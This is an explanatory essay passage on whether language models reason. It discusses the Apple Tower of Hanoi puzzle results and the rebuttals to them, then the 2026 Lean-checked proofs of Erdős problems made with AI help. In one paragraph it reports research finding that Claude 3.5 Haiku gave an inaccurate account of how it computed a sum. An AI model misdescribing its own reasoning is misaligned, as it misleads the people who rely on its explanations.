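Reasoning is easier to test, if it means reaching a conclusion through steps that support it, including on problems new to the model. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported a reasoning failure that some critics treated as decisive. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that write out intermediate steps, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

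The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. On small puzzles, the step-by-step models did no better than ordinary versions that answered directly. On medium ones they did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the step-by-step models failed, those models wrote fewer intermediate tokens, even though they were well below their token limit. They failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

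One objection is that a long solution punishes small error rates. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model like this would seem to collapse between 8 and 12 discs without any change in how it works. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is common on the internet and the river puzzle is rarer at that size, so familiarity probably mattered too.

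Alex Lawsen (2025) raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began as a joke and listed an AI model as co-author. The largest Hanoi solutions did not fit in the permitted output, and the river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution, so the models lost points for not solving them. The second objection is correct and damaging. The first explains less, because a 10-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, and the models had up to 64,000. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve 15 discs, but that program is a textbook exercise, which they may have remembered.

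In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at Spain's CSIC reran the two disputed puzzles. They found that models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the unsolvable versions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could work in short stages. Later that year, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It asked a model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. Every prompt also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry out a plan it was given.

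The written steps may be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught at school.

### Proofs in 2026

A mathematical proof avoids that difficulty because its validity doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. A program such as Lean can check every step against the rules of logic.

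One of the first clear cases came in January 2026, with a problem about factorials by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. (The factorial $n!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$.) It concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. For example, $a=3$, $b=5$ and $n=6$ work, because $3!\,5! = 720$ divides $6!\,2! = 1440$, but $a=4$, $b=6$ and $n=8$ don't. Erdős asked, in effect, whether $a+b$ can exceed $n$ by more than a constant times $\log n$ infinitely often when $a$ and $b$ are both a fair fraction of $n$.

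Kevin Barreto obtained a proof that it can, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that wrote the proof in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026) put it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The proof sets $n=2m$, $a=m$ and $b=m+k$, which simplifies the condition to $\binom{m+k}{k}$ dividing $\binom{2m}{m}$. That holds if every prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ at least as many times as it divides $\binom{m+k}{k}$.

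Ernst Kummer proved that the number of those divisions for the second number equals the number of carries when one adds $m$ to itself in base $p$. In base 2, for instance, 3 is 11, and 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, so $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ is divisible by 2 twice. For primes above $2k$, there are always enough carries. If $p^e$ divides one of the numbers from $m+1$ to $m+k$, the last $e$ digits of $m$ are all larger than $p/2$, so each produces a carry. For smaller primes, a typical $m$ has a carry at about half its digits, which is more than enough. Counting the exceptions between $M$ and $2M$ shows that they are too few to fill the range, so some $m$ works for all the small primes at once.

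Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. Many human proofs recombine known ideas, and those who describe language models as parrots could say the same of this one, but the recombination had to be valid at every step.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which pairs language models with automatic checking, later solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, according to SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026). Villatoro's *La marabunta de demostraciones matemáticas de OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 families of problems, out of about 4,000 that it had tried. OpenAI therefore made at least partial progress on about 9% of the families it tried.

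Two weeks before that release, OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems, and Pastor (2026), in *OpenAI asegura que su IA ha resuelto más de 100 problemas matemáticos*, asked what "solve" means. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive had already announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Problem 728 raised a different difficulty, because Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers and people had to work out what he had meant. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but it can't check whether that statement is new or is the one mathematicians cared about.

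With those conditions met, the proofs show that the models reason in the sense used here, at least in mathematics. Blind search with a checker to discard failures would not be enough to find them. If a proof has 1,000 tokens and there are only ten plausible options for each, there are $10^{1000}$ candidates, so the model must choose well almost every time. The Apple results are still evidence that a model can reason this way and then lose its place in a long routine task.

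The proofs are much less relevant to understanding. The second premise of the parrot argument is about a link from words to the world, but a factorial isn't something anyone can see or touch. If grasping a mathematical term just means using it correctly in inferences, the models grasp many of them. That is little evidence that they understand "rabbit", because the dispute there is about whether correct use is enough. Searle would have said that the man in the room can also prove theorems without understanding them.

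Some specialists worry more about whether people will understand the results. In *Los genios de "lápiz y papel" contra la máquina insaciable*, Martínez Ron (2026) reported in September on their fear that the technological race is damaging the way science produces knowledge. Making results understandable can take extra work. For example, Lean had already accepted the proof of Problem 728 when Sothanaphan translated it into a form that mathematicians could read.
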